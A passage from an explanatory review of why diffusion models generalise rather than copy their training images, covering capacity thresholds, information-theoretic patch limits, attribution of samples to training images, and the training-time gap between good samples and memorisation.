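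To test their explanation, Wang and colleagues divided the images into two sets that differed in mean or variance along one main direction. Networks trained on these sets agreed much less. This supports the explanation, though sets divided this way also differ in ways that the mean and covariance don't capture. The agreement also depends on the fact that a distribution fully determines its score. Two diffusion models that learn the same distribution therefore learn the same path from noise to image. In a generative adversarial network, which turns a random code into an image in one pass, the codes can be rotated without changing the distribution of images, so two such networks can produce different images from the same code.

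The linear case can also be solved for finite n. On average, a linear denoiser fitted to n images behaves like the ideal one at a higher noise variance κ, where

κ = σ² + (κ/n) Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + κ)

and the sum runs over the d principal directions of the data. Suppose that every λ is 1, σ² is 0.1 and there are as many images as dimensions. Then κ is 0.37, so the denoiser keeps 73% of the deviation from the mean when it should keep 91%. With ten times as many images it keeps 90%. For photographs, the loss is worst in low-variance directions, which carry fine detail, so too little data pulls samples towards the average image and smooths their texture.

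Wang and colleagues tested whether neural networks behave the same way by training them on sets of 300 to 30,000 images. Networks trained on 1,000 or fewer mostly copied their training images. The theory does not cover this range, because linear denoisers cannot store individual images. With 3,000 or more, the samples were no closer to the half of the data used for training than to the other half. At 3,000 the faces were smoother and nearer to the average face, as the theory predicts, and the missing variation had returned by about 30,000. Every run lasted 50,000 steps, so the networks made a hundred times as many passes through the smallest sets as through the largest. The size at which copying stopped is therefore ambiguous in the same way as in the cosmology study.

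The theory also ranks starting noises by how much two networks should disagree. With 30,000 faces, this ranking had a correlation of 0.33 with the disagreements between U-Nets, modest for a prediction that needs only the covariance and n. The disagreements were also much larger than predicted. Mean and covariance therefore explain the broad resemblance between the networks' images, but not everything the networks learn.

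### Can a sample be traced to a training image?

An image that copies nothing could still depend on one training example. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, tested this by generating an image and then checking what the model would have produced from the same noise if one example had been missing from its training set. The largest change that any single omission causes is the image's counterfactual radius. A small radius means that no single example was necessary to produce the image.

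Retraining a model for every omission would take far too much computation, so they built ensembles of diffusion models that average their predictions at each denoising step. They assigned each training example to a different group of networks, with all groups the same size, and trained only those networks on it. They could then remove an example by dropping its group from the ensemble. Every other example still has at least one remaining network that trained on it, because its group is the same size as the dropped group but not identical to it. In principle, twenty networks in groups of ten would be enough for 184,756 examples.

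Across 24 ensembles, trained on 256 to 162,770 images from seven datasets, the average radius fell as the training set grew. A power law in training-set size explained 85% of the variation for changes measured in pixels and 59% for images compared by content. The decline also held when all the pictures of one person, or all the works by one artist, were left out together.

Dai and Gifford ruled out several other explanations for the decline in radius. Their main runs used roughly equal numbers of steps within each dataset, so they compared ensembles trained on 10,627 and 162,770 faces for equal epochs, and the radius still fell. A single image is a smaller share of a larger set, so they divided a collection of handwritten digits into 96 parts and always removed one part. The radius fell again. To check that the ensembles were not causing the decline, they trained 1,282 ordinary models on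 256 or 1,024 digits, leaving out one image at a time, and found the same result.

Images whose pixels are only black or white can be checked for an exact match. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical whichever training image was removed. For most samples, removing some training image still changed something, so dependence on individual images declines steeply but disappears completely in only a few cases.

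The nearest training image also becomes a poor guide to where a sample came from. An ensemble trained on 50,000 artworks generated a landscape whose nearest match was a view of Castel Gandolfo by the painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work from training left the landscape largely unchanged. Dai and Gifford suggest this is probably because many examples in a large set share the same features, so no single example is needed. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, removing duplicates could make samples easier to trace even as it reduces copying.

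Dai and Gifford conclude that tracing a sample to one image, person or artist is practically impossible for today's commercial models. This extends a trend measured on at most 162,770 images to models trained on around a billion, and it concerns average behaviour, so a model can still copy particular images. They also cite evidence that such models produce near-identical copies in roughly one sample in a million.

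## Is the network simply too small to store the data?

The simplest explanation for the decline in copying is that the network has too few parameters to store the training set. To match the empirical score, a network has to steer noisy images towards a different target around each of the n training images, and p parameters can encode only a limited number of targets. Above a threshold of n*(p) images, the network can learn only a smoothed version of that score. Yoon and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023 in "Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize".

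A network that was far too small would not memorise its training images, but it would produce blur. For limited capacity to explain why diffusion models generate good images without memorising, the population score must also be easier to represent than the empirical score. This is clearly true for data from a standard normal distribution, where the best denoiser divides the noisy value by 1 + σ² whatever the size of the training set. The formula for the empirical score, by contrast, contains every training image. *Provable Separations Between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* treats the general case, showing that the two scores differ in how well networks can approximate them.

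### A network simple enough to solve

*Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (George, Veiga and Macris, 2025) calculates the threshold exactly for a random-feature network. Its first layer multiplies the noisy image by fixed random weights and applies a nonlinear function to produce a list of features. Training adjusts only the second layer, which computes each output value as a weighted sum of the features. The data come from a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, and each noise level has its own network. The paper lets d, n and the number of features grow together in fixed proportions. In this limit, random fluctuations average out, and the training and test errors of the best-fitting network have exact formulas.

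Both errors are easy to interpret at low noise. The training loss splits into two parts:

training loss = loss of the empirical score + h × distance from the empirical score

Here h is the noise variance, and the distance is the mean squared difference between the network's score and the empirical score. At low noise the empirical score has almost no loss, so the training loss measures only how far the network's score is from it. The test error measures how far the network's score is from the population score.

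At diffusion time t = 0.01, networks with far fewer features than training images had a low test error, and their training error barely changed with network size. Networks with far more features than images had a low training error and a high test error. The test error climbed steeply where the number of features was about equal to the number of images.

A count of equations suggests why the change happens there. At low noise, the empirical score requires a particular output near each training image, so each of the d output values has n conditions to satisfy. It has one adjustable weight per feature, so n features are enough to satisfy them all. The network's trained parameters number d times its features, which turns the threshold into

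n*(p) = p/d

This network can memorise its training set when it has at least as many trained parameters as the set has pixel values.

The size of the weights matters too. The empirical score is very steep close to a training image, with a slope of about 1/h (50 at t = 0.01), so a network needs large weights to reproduce it. When George and colleagues increased a penalty on large weights, the training error rose at low noise and the test error fell. Gu and colleagues similarly found that weight decay reduced copying in U-Nets.

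These errors measure the quality of the score, and a poor score does not always lead to copies. George and colleagues added noise to a training image up to t = 0.1, ran the sampler from there until almost no noise remained, and recorded how often it returned a training image. It often did when there were more features than images and training used 50 noise draws per image, but it never did when there were more images than features. Because every run began beside a training image, the test shows only that samples stay near a memorised image once they arrive. A sample starting from pure noise might not arrive there, and in the kernel model of Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues the sampler can miss the memorised regions altogether.

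George and colleagues also trained U-Nets of two sizes for 4,000 epochs on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothing. Copying increased as n/p fell. This confirms the direction of the effect, but two network sizes give little information about where the threshold lies for a U-Net.

### Which solution has the lower loss?

The calculation above assumes that training reaches the exact minimum. A network of intermediate size could instead, for example, learn the overall pattern or store as many images as will fit. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) compares the training losses of these two outcomes.

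Their data come from K clusters, each a Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction. Their denoiser has the form of the optimal denoiser for a mixture of M Gaussians, and training adjusts the M centres and one shared width. M is the model's capacity, and the model has about Md parameters, where d is the dimension of the data. When M equals K, the model can represent the population score exactly. When M equals n, the number of training images, it can place a component of zero width on each image, which gives the empirical score. A larger model can represent any function a smaller one can, so extra capacity never prevents a model from generalising.

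Between these extremes, Buchanan and colleagues define a partially memorising denoiser. It places its M components on M of the training images and ignores the rest, so every sample it generates is a copy. Their hypothesis is that a trained model copies when this denoiser has a lower training loss than the population denoiser. In high dimensions, and with well-separated clusters, they prove that the losses exceed the minimum by approximately

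- population denoiser: d s²σ²/(s² + σ²)
- partially memorising denoiser: C (1 − M/n) d s², with C between 1 and 2

The population denoiser makes some error on every image because it can determine only which cluster the image came from, so it cannot remove all of the noise. The partially memorising denoiser restores its M stored images almost perfectly. For the others, it returns a different image from the same cluster, or an average of several, with a squared error between one and two times d s².

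Setting the losses equal gives the crossover at a single noise level:

M/n = 1 − σ²/(C(s² + σ²))

With 1,000 training images and C = 2, when the noise is as strong as the variation within a cluster (σ = s), storing images gives the lower loss once the model has more than 750 components. At σ = s/3 it takes 950, because the population denoiser has a lower loss when there is less noise to remove. The training loss averages over noise levels, so the overall crossover is an average of the crossovers at each level, weighted by how much that level counts in the loss. If the weighting is fixed, the crossover is a fixed fraction of n.

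Buchanan and colleagues tested this by training models with different values of n, d and K, and recording the smallest M at which at least half of the 50 generated samples were copies under the one-third ratio test. They then searched for a weighting of noise levels that made the predicted crossover match these results. On settings that they had left out of the search, the predictions were off by only one or two components on average. The crossover was always at about

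M = (4/5) n

The accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because Buchanan and colleagues chose the weighting to fit the results instead of taking it from their training loss, so the theory did not predict the number 4/5. The test does support the claim that the fraction stays the same as n, d and K vary. It also shows that a model can start copying before it has room for the whole training set. They repeated the experiment with clothing silhouettes filled in with random colours, which are closer to real images, and saw a similar transition.

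In terms of parameters, M = (4/5)n means that n*(p) is about 1.25 p/d, compared with p/d for the random-feature network. Although the two models are quite different, copying in both takes roughly as many trained parameters as there are numbers in the training set.

Real U-Nets memorise far fewer images than this rule suggests. The widest network that Gu and colleagues tested had 219 million parameters, enough for 70,000 to 90,000 CIFAR-10 images under the two formulas. But at least 90% of its samples reproduced training images only when the training set had about 5,000 images or fewer. Part of the gap could come from the architecture, since a U-Net uses the same parameters for every noise level and the same filters at every position. Part could come from training, which may have ended before the network used all of its capacity. Gu and colleagues' measure is therefore a lower bound on what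 a network could store.

### How much information identifies a training image?

Limiting what the network can observe would also prevent copying. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) studies denoisers that keep the entire training set but compute each output pixel from only part of the noisy image, such as a small patch around that pixel. The pixel's value is an average over the training images, weighted by how probable each one is given that part. If the denoiser uses the whole noisy image, this gives the empirical score.

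They prove that copying depends on the mutual information between the view and the clean image, which measures how much the view reveals about that image. Picking out one of n equally likely images takes ln n units of information. For 50,000 images this is 10.8, equivalent to about 16 yes-or-no answers. If the view carries more information than ln n, the probability concentrates on a single training image and the model memorises. With less, many images remain plausible and the model blends them.

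There are consequently three ways to prevent copying: more noise, more data or a smaller view. Their effects are easy to compare if every pixel value is an independent Gaussian with standard deviation s. Each value in view then carries ½ ln(1 + s²/σ²) units of information, so for a view of k values the boundary is at

(k/2) ln(1 + s²/σ²) = ln n

Setting k = d and solving for σ gives the collapse level σ_C of Biroli and colleagues, below which the view identifies a training image. The table shows this level for 32 × 32 colour images.

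| View | Values in view | Level with 50,000 images | Level with 1 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 3,072 | 11.9 s | 10.5 s |
| 9 × 9 patch | 243 | 3.3 s | 2.9 s |
| 5 × 5 patch | 75 | 1.7 s | 1.5 s |
| 3 × 3 patch | 27 | 0.90 s | 0.75 s |

Restricting the view to a 5 × 5 patch lowers the level far more than using twenty times as many images does. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs resemble each other, so a patch carries less information than the table assumes, and the levels would be even lower. The change at the boundary is sharp for large views but gradual for small patches.

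Hunt and colleagues checked the boundary on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of faces by computing how concentrated the probabilities became for 5 × 5 patches. Nobody can calculate the mutual information of real images exactly, so they compared the results with an upper bound that uses only the images' covariance. The measured values stayed close to the bound or below it, and levelled off at ln n, as predicted.

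A model that sees too small a patch of the image also denoises poorly. In a test at σ = 1, 7 × 7 patches gave the best result on a new image. With 15 × 15 patches the model restored a training image perfectly but a new image badly, and with 5 × 5 patches it did poorly on both. The best patch size was about the largest that avoided memorisation. This size shrinks roughly in proportion to σ as the noise falls during sampling, so a good model has to rely on smaller and smaller regions.

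This restriction reduces how much data a model needs. For an image L pixels wide with the statistics of natural photographs, Hunt and colleagues estimate that the logarithm of the number of training images, ln n, has to grow only as L^ε, where ε is typically 0.1 to 0.3. With ε = 0.2, going from 32 to 1,024 pixels on a side doubles ln n, which squares the number of images needed. For the empirical score with independent pixels, ln n would have to grow a thousandfold. The estimate applies only to this restricted class of denoisers and assumes that images look statistically similar at every scale, apart from a small correction.

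These denoisers store every training image and still generate new ones, so having enough capacity to store the data does not by itself lead to copying. Whether the theory applies to a trained network depends on whether the network also bases each part of its output on a limited patch of the image. Early in training, real networks come close to doing so. The patch model predicted individual images from U-Nets and diffusion transformers with a typical r² of around 0.9 after 10 to 30 epochs, where 1 would be a perfect match. The agreement slowly declined with further training. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves out other biases from the architecture or training, such as a preference for nearly linear functions.

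Pai and colleagues fit their critical set size n_c to trained networks. In their simplified Gaussian model, copying ends abruptly as the set size n grows, but in U-Nets the transition was gradual, spanning more than a tenfold range of n. They account for this by assuming that the data consist of many independent groups of features, each of which stops being memorised at its own set size. The resulting formula has nine fitted constants and describes networks of four sizes well. It fits better than a formula that uses a generic S-shaped curve instead of the Gaussian model.

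In Pai and colleagues' experiments, n_c grew roughly in proportion to the network's width. This is slower than both of the simpler theories predict, because they have n_c growing in proportion to p, and doubling the width of a convolutional layer quadruples its parameters. Gu and colleagues' results suggest faster growth, since their model memorised about five times as many images at 2.5 times the width. Pai and colleagues leave open how n_c depends on the architecture and the training process, and no theory can yet predict it for a U-Net unless several are trained first.

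### Networks with room to spare

Limited capacity is probably not the main reason that diffusion models generalise, because networks with ample room to memorise their training data can still generalise well. Marion and Wu trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The larger networks started copying sooner, but the best samples they produced before that point were closer to the true distribution than those of smaller networks. The default network had 93 million parameters, about 15 for every pixel value in the set of 2,048 images. It eventually memorised that set, but only after a phase of generating new images. Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) also report in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* that heavily overparameterised models generalise before they memorise.

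Limited capacity is therefore sufficient to prevent a network from memorising its whole training set, but it is not necessary. The largest image generators probably are too small to memorise theirs. Even at 32 by 32 pixels, a billion images contain about three trillion pixel values, so under the p/d rule a network would need trillions of parameters to store them all. A smaller network could still store some of its training images, as Buchanan and colleagues' partially memorising denoiser does, so any particular image might be memorised.

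For smaller training sets, the explanation has to involve how training proceeds. George and colleagues' threshold applies to a network after unlimited training. They point out that Bonnaire and colleagues analyse the same kind of network at finite training times and find that it generalises for a period before it memorises, even when it has enough features to memorise every image.

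## Does copying start later when there is more data?

In 2025, two groups independently measured when diffusion models start copying during training. Both found that the training time before copying starts grows in proportion to the number of training images. The generalisation time τ_gen is when samples first become good, and the memorisation time τ_mem is when copies begin to appear.

### Two clocks in one training run

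Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They converted the images to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels, so d = 1,024. The networks had 1 to 16 million parameters, and the published version adds one with 0.26 million. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which carries part of each parameter change over into the next step. Most developers use Adam, but it adjusts the step size separately for every parameter, which makes training time harder to interpret. Batches contained 512 images, or the whole training set if it was smaller.

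At 40 points in each run they measured the FID of the samples and the share of copies under the one-third ratio test. With 4 million parameters, the FID reached its minimum after about 100,000 steps whatever the size of the training set. The share of copies stayed at zero until much later, and the date of the first copies did depend on n. When they plotted the share of copies against τ/n instead of τ, the curves for different set sizes fell on top of each other and began to rise at about 300. So for this network

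τ_gen ≈ 100,000 steps

τ_mem ≈ 300 n steps

The two times are equal at n = 100,000/300, or about 330 images. With fewer images, the network starts copying before its samples reach their best quality, so there is no good time to stop training. With more images, copying starts after that point, and the gap between the two times grows with each added image.

| Training images n | Good samples from step | Copies due from step |
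|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100,000 | 77,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 310,000 |
| 4,096 | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

The run with 1,024 faces shows both phases. None of its samples were copies after 190,000 steps, but a third to a half were after 1.62 million (the supplement gives both 34.1% and 47.2%). The model had a better FID when it was copying, 19.1 compared with 35.1 at the earlier point. This does not fit Bonnaire and colleagues' description of the FID as flat after τ_gen. The step at which copies first appear doesn't depend on FID, though, and it stayed proportional to n when they changed the ratio threshold from one third to a half or a quarter.

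Training and test loss give a second way to tell when memorisation begins. They fell together at first, and then the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose. The time at which they diverged also grew in proportion to the training set size n. They always diverged before the first copies appeared, because a network has to fit the empirical score quite closely before its samples reproduce training images.

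The result for the largest run is less clear than it appears in the table. The network trained on 32,768 faces for 11 million steps, past the point where the linear rule predicts copying, but its test loss was still close to its training loss. A network of 4 million parameters may be too small to memorise that many faces, however long it trains. The evidence for the linear rule is therefore stronger for the smaller sets than for the largest.

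The paper won one of four best-paper awards at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. NeurIPS (2025) highlighted how the paper pairs the two measured timescales with a mathematical model that explains them. Copying starts late in the model because a network learns the sharp, image-specific features of the empirical score last.

### Larger networks run both clocks faster

Bonnaire and colleagues changed the size of the network through its base width W, the number of channels in the first level of the U-Net. Both times shrank in proportion to the width:

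τ_gen ≈ 3,000,000 / W

τ_mem ∝ n / W

The network with 4 million parameters has W = 32, and the first formula gives 94,000 steps, close to the 100,000 above. Doubling the width halves both times. At W = 64, with 16 million parameters, the network should start producing good samples after about 47,000 steps and copies after about 150 steps per training image.

Width cancels out of the ratio τ_mem/τ_gen, which is roughly n/330 for every network wider than the smallest. A wider network has fewer steps between its first good samples and its first copies, but it also needs fewer steps to produce good samples. The training-set size at which the two times are equal, about 330 faces, therefore hardly changed as the parameter count rose from 1 million to 16 million. If limited capacity were the only thing preventing copies, that size should have changed a great deal.

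### Three regions

These results and the capacity limit n*(p) fit on one diagram, with the number of training images on one axis and the number of parameters on the other. Bonnaire and colleagues divide it into three regions.

| Region | Training images | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | fewer than about 330 | copies appear before the samples are good |
| Dynamical regularisation | from about 330 to n*(p) | good new samples, then copies if training continues |
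| Architectural regularisation | more than n*(p) | no memorisation, however long training lasts |

The lower boundary barely changes with the size of the network, while n*(p) rises. The middle region therefore grows as networks get larger, and a heavily overparameterised network can fall inside it. Whether such a network copies its training data depends on when its developers stop training it.

They drew the boundaries from data by finding the smallest training set for which the network had produced no copies by a chosen stopping time. They used stopping times of τ_gen, 3τ_gen and 8τ_gen. The boundary rose with each later stopping time, as expected if copying spreads to larger training sets as training continues. For the smallest networks, it stopped rising, which they interpret as the capacity limit.

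The position of n*(p) is the least certain part of the diagram. It refers to unlimited training, but Bonnaire and colleagues estimated it from runs of 2 million steps, reasoning that the boundary had stopped moving by then. They tested at most five network sizes, all small by current standards, so the shape of this upper boundary for larger U-Nets is an extrapolation. They list the narrow range of p among the limits of their work.

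### Is the delay only a matter of repetition?

The linear rule could also arise simply because copying begins once the network has seen every image some fixed number of times. With a fixed batch size B, the network has seen each image about τB/n times after τ steps, so τ_mem would again be proportional to n. In the face experiments with batches of 512, a rate of 300 steps per image corresponds to about 150,000 views of each image, whatever the set size. Those runs cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

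Full-batch training can test whether copying starts later with more data only because the network sees each image less often. If every step uses all n images, then after τ steps the network has seen each image τ times, whatever the size of n. If copying depended only on this repetition, it should start at the same step for every set size. Bonnaire and colleagues ran this test with 128, 256 and 512 faces, and the number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to n. With a larger training set, the network therefore had to see each image more times before it began to copy.

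The face datasets differed in size by only a factor of four. The researchers tested a wider range with artificial data. They drew up to 4,096 points in eight dimensions from a mixture of two Gaussians and trained a network of about 100,000 parameters on the full batch. Because they knew the true distribution, they could directly measure its distance from the model's distribution. This distance fell to near zero at a time that did not depend on n, then rose again, along with the share of copies, at a time proportional to n. Favero and colleagues also found, in tests accompanying their own theory, that τ_mem hardly changed between small batches and the full batch.

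Marion and Wu confirmed the linear growth with n on CIFAR-10, but one of their results is hard to reconcile with the full-batch face runs. At a fixed set size, the number of steps before their networks started to memorise was inversely proportional to the batch size. The repetition account predicts this, because τB/n then stays the same. The two sets of experiments barely overlap, since Marion and Wu used Adam with batches of 16 to 128, and the face runs used SGD with batches of 128 or more. A larger batch may speed up memorisation only until it gives a precise enough estimate of the gradient, but this is a guess, because neither study varied the batch across both ranges.

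Both accounts give the same practical rule, because developers normally keep the batch size fixed as the dataset grows. It is still an open question whether to compare training recipes by steps or by passes over the data.

### Half a billion parameters

Bonnaire and colleagues used small networks. Favero and colleagues trained a U-Net with about 0.5 billion parameters on 2,048 to 16,384 colour images from CIFAR-10. Even the largest of these sets contains about 50 million pixel values, a tenth of the number of parameters. They trained with Adam for 262,144 steps with batches of 128, repeated each run three times, and tested 32,768 generated images at a time with the one-third ratio.

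The onset of copying, τ_mem, was estimated as the first training step at which the gap between training and test loss exceeded a fixed threshold. It grew with the training set size n as a power law with an exponent close to 1. By the end of training, the share of generated samples that were copies ranged from 1% for the largest training set to 100% for the smaller ones.

The model trained on 16,384 images had an FID of 5.4 at the split, and none of its samples were copies. This is the clearest evidence that a network with ample capacity to memorise can still generate good new images. The FID is somewhat better than it should be, because the comparison set was all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the 16,384 used for training. After the split, the FID got worse, even though at most about 1% of the model's samples were copies by the end. So a model's image quality can decline well before it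 copies often, and stopping training at the split guards against both problems.

Linear growth also lets developers predict when to stop training. Favero and colleagues fitted the power law to sets of at most 2,048 images and used it to forecast τ_mem for 16,384 images, coming within 12% of the measured value. A developer could therefore measure the stopping time on small subsets, where memorisation starts sooner, and scale it up.

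### Two face models that part ways

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared their pairs of face networks only at the end of training. Favero and colleagues repeated the comparison throughout training, with two sets of only 2,048 CelebA faces that shared no images.

Up to τ_mem, the two networks generated nearly identical images. After that, their images became steadily less similar, and each network's images moved closer to its own training set. So the agreement that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found with 100,000 faces also occurs with 2,048 if training stops by τ_mem.

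However, some of the matching faces from the two networks were incoherent. Favero and colleagues attribute this to partial learning, in which a model has learned local structure but not how the parts of a face fit together.

### Fine-tuning and text

They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which had already been trained on about two billion captioned images, by training its U-Net further on up to 8,192 new images at 256 by 256 pixels. The training and test losses again diverged at a time proportional to n. At an early stopping point of 8,192 steps, 200 generated images were about as similar to their nearest training images, measured by SSCD features, as real images in the collection are to each other. After 262,144 steps the similarity had doubled, and some samples were recognisable copies of training images.

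With batches of 16, the early stopping point came after 16 passes over the images, or one step per image. The grey faces took about 300 steps per image with much larger batches. However, the test with batches of 16 measured how quickly a trained model memorises new images, not what the model had kept from its original two billion.

The text experiment used a masked diffusion model, in which the noise hides characters and the network learns to fill them in. The model had 165 million parameters and trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages of 256 characters each, so the largest set was about as long as a short novel. The measure of copying was the number of characters in a generated passage that matched the nearest training passage, position by position. The model first got better at predicting unseen text and then began to reproduce its training passages with a few letters wrong, again at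 a time proportional to n. This measure of copying does not use the one-third ratio or pixel distance, so the linear rule does not depend on how image researchers define a copy.

### When the rules are too deep for the data

Nobody can check whether a new photograph follows the true distribution, so Favero and colleagues used an artificial grammar in which every valid string is known. Each string starts from one of 16 top symbols, which expands into a pair of symbols by one of four equally likely rules. Each symbol in the pair expands in the same way, and three rounds produce a string of eight visible symbols. There are 16 × 4⁷ = 262,144 valid strings. The same group had earlier found that a network needs about v·m^(L+1) strings to learn all the rules, where v is the number of symbols, m the number of rules per symbol and L the number of rounds. For this grammar, that is 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 strings.

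A network with about 400 million parameters behaved as this number predicts. When trained on 256 strings, it produced valid strings only once it was copying. When trained on 16,384, it made errors in fewer than 15% of its strings after roughly 4,096 steps, long before it first copied a training string. When training stopped at 32,768 steps, it used all the rules about equally often and combined them independently, as the true grammar does.

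A deeper grammar, with five rounds and three rules per symbol, shows what happens in between. The same formula applies to each level of rules separately:

| Level of rules | Strings needed |
|---|---|
| 1 (neighbouring symbols) | 144 |
| 2 | 432 |
| 3 | 1,296 |
| 4 | 3,888 |
| 5 (the whole string) | 11,664 |

Favero and colleagues trained on 1,024 strings. The network learned the lowest levels one after another, but its errors at levels 4 and 5 fell only when it started copying. Before that, it wrote plausible fragments that did not form a valid string. Two such networks with separate training sets still produced similar outputs until τ_mem, as the face models had.

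So each level of structure has its own τ_gen, which depends on the grammar and not on n. The samples are only as good as the deepest level the model learns before it starts copying. Adding data delays copying and also makes deeper levels learnable.

Wang, Finn and Liu (2026), in *The two clocks and the innovation window*, made this race visible with a rule whose difficulty they could adjust. Their images have 36 pixels, each either −1 or +1, divided into groups of G pixels, and every group must contain an even number of −1s. Larger groups make the rule harder, because no smaller subset of the pixels gives any hint about it. Diffusion transformers learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for G = 2, 10,000 for G = 3 and 100,000 for G = 4. The start of copying hardly depended on G. It followed

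τ_mem ≈ 35 n^1.14

which means about 460,000 steps for 4,096 images, and 2.2 times as many whenever n doubles. With G = 6, the networks failed to learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 images because copying came first, but they learned it from 4,096 or more. With G = 9 or above, no network learned it within a million steps, and every valid image beyond chance came from memorisation. A long delay before copying is therefore useful only if the network can learn the structure of the data in the meantime.

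### From thousands of images to billions

Commercial image generators train on up to billions of images. If the rule of 300 steps per image held at that scale, a model trained on one billion images would start copying after 3 × 10¹¹ steps. Bonnaire and colleagues' typical run of 2 million steps took about 50 hours on two graphics processors, so at that pace it would take more than 800 years. Marion and Wu conjecture that in most practical settings copying starts later than any reasonable training budget allows. *Why diffusion models in generative AI don't memorize*, from LPENS, the Paris physics laboratory where three of the face study's four authors work, draws the same conclusion.

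The general direction of this argument is probably right, but the number of years means little. The constant of 300 comes from one small network, one optimiser and one batch size. Adam reached both phases in far fewer steps on the same faces, and wider networks are faster. The parity experiments took around 110 steps per image for 4,096 images, and the Stable Diffusion run stopped at one step per image. Favero and colleagues' forecast covered an eightfold increase in n, whereas going from 16,384 images to a billion is about a 60,000-fold increase. Nearly all the image experiments also used 32 by 32 pixels.

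The rule also describes a training set as a whole, and a model may start copying some images much earlier than others. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) used the same kind of artificial grammar and recorded when each training string first appeared among the generated ones. More typical strings appeared sooner, although every string occurred exactly once in the training set. Fragments of training strings also began to recur before any complete copy appeared. A model can therefore begin to memorise before it generates any full copies, and a few early copies may barely change the average loss.

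Bonnaire and colleagues accept that their result does not rule out copying by commercial models. They expect models trained on large, varied datasets to avoid the kind of memorisation they studied, but note that other researchers have extracted training images from some industrial models. They see early stopping as most useful where data are scarce, as in the physical sciences, because models there start copying so soon after they begin to produce good samples that ordinary training can continue past that point.

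## Why is the memorising part of the solution learned so slowly?

The training time before a model starts copying its training images grows with the training set size n, while the time before its samples become good does not. Both facts follow from gradient descent learning some parts of a function much faster than others. The empirical score has a smooth part, which is nearly the same for every training set, and sharp bumps around individual training images. Gradient descent learns the bumps last, and the model copies only once the network has learned them.

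### Fast and slow components

Take the simplest kind of network, whose output is a sum of fixed patterns, each multiplied by an adjustable weight. The training loss is then quadratic in the weights, and it is always possible to regroup the patterns so that each weight changes independently of the others. If c is one of these weights and c* is its best value, gradient descent with small steps gives

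c(τ) − c* = (c(0) − c*) e^(−λτ)

Here λ is an eigenvalue, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the weight moves away from c*, and τ counts steps in units that absorb the learning rate. A weight with λ = 1 is 95% of the way to its best value by τ = 3. A weight with λ = 0.01 is only 3% of the way by then, and doesn't reach 95% until τ = 300. The learning time is therefore about 1/λ, and a network that stops training at time τ has learned only the components whose λ is larger than roughly 1/τ.

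Very wide neural networks can behave almost like sums of fixed patterns. With a suitable starting scale, each parameter barely moves during training, which theorists call lazy training. The eigenvalues then come from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another.

### Each bump has a small share of the loss

The training loss is an average over n images. At low noise, a noisy image lands near the training image xᵢ only when it started as xᵢ, which happens in one draw out of n. A bump around xᵢ therefore affects only 1/n of the loss, so its eigenvalue is proportional to 1/n. All n images contribute to the smooth part, so its eigenvalues do not shrink as the dataset grows. Other things being equal, a bump takes about n times as long to learn as the smooth part.

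This argument also explains why showing the network every image at every step does not remove the delay. With the full training set in each batch, every bump is pushed at every step, but averaging over n images reduces the push to 1/n of its strength. With one image per batch, a bump gets a full-strength push once every n steps. The average progress per step is the same, which fits the finding that full-batch training on faces still needed a number of steps proportional to n. The argument does not explain why larger batches made copying start earlier for Marion and Wu, but they trained with Adam, so an argument about plain gradient descent does not directly apply.

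### A network whose training has an exact solution

Bonnaire and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for the random-feature network that George, Veiga and Macris had solved for unlimited training. With F features, fixed first-layer weights W and trained second-layer weights A, its estimate of the score is

s(y) = (1/√F) A tanh(Wy/√d)

Training changes only A, which starts at zero, so the problem is linear and has an exact solution at every τ. The rest of the set-up follows the earlier calculation, except that the theory also covers non-Gaussian data, provided they have mean zero and no extreme outliers. Most of the simulations still use a standard Gaussian.

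How fast each component of the solution is learned depends on its eigenvalue λ in an F × F matrix, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of features responds together across the noisy training images. A component with eigenvalue λ takes about (F/d)/(Δλ) to learn, where Δ = 1 − e^(−2t) is the noise variance. When there are many more features than images and many more images than dimensions, the eigenvalues fall into separate groups.

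| Eigenvalues | Number | Typical size | Depend on | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | d | F/d | the covariance of the data | 1/Δ |
| Small | n | F/n | the particular training images | n/(dΔ) |
| Equal to s² | F − n − d | s² | neither | no effect on the losses |

There are as many small eigenvalues as training images, as the picture of one bump per image suggests. In a simulation with d = 100, 800 images and 6,400 features, the large eigenvalues lay between about 10 and 45, while the small ones were close to zero. Changing the covariance of the data moved the large eigenvalues but not the small ones.

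The slowest component that matters sits at the lower edge of the small group, and Bonnaire and colleagues derive its position exactly:

λ_min = s² + v²(√(F/n) − 1)²

τ_mem ≈ (F/d) / (Δ λ_min)

The constants s² and v² depend on the noise level and on the function applied to the features, here tanh. The constant v² measures the strength of the nonlinear part of a feature's response to a clean image. In a purely linear network, both constants are zero, the small eigenvalues vanish, and the network cannot store individual images. The original formulas use ψp for F/d and ψn for n/d.

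Suppose F/d = 6,400 and s² is small enough to ignore. The times below are in units of 1/(Δv²), and the image counts assume d = 100.

| Images n | n/d | √(F/n) | λ_min / v² | τ_mem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,200 | 32 | 14.1 | 173 | 37 |
| 6,400 | 64 | 10.0 | 81 | 79 |
| 12,800 | 128 | 7.1 | 37 | 174 |

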